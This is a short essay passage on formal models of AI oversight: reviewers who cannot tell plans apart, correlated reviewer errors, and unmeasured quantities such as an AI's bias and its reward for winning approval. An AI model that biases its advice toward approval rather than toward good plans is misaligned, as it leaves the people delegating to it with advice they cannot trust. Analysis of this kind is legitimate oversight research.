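The best reason to rely on the models is that some of their conclusions need very few assumptions. A reviewer who can't tell two plans apart has to treat them alike, however intelligent the AI is and whatever it wants. Reviewers who agree because they share errors add little evidence, whether they are people or machines. These conclusions justify introducing independent checks before adding more approval steps.

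The strongest argument against relying on the models is that their conclusions about delegation depend on quantities nobody has measured. One is how an AI's bias grows with the gap in knowledge between it and the person delegating, which determines whether delegating a broad question to it is sensible or disastrous. Another is whether the AI's reward for approval exceeds its loss from a bad plan, which determines whether a better-informed AI is safer.

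Hanson's reply doesn't remove this difficulty, because nobody can apply even a simple model without estimates of these quantities. The models are therefore more useful for deciding which checks a reviewer needs than for predicting how safe he will be with them.
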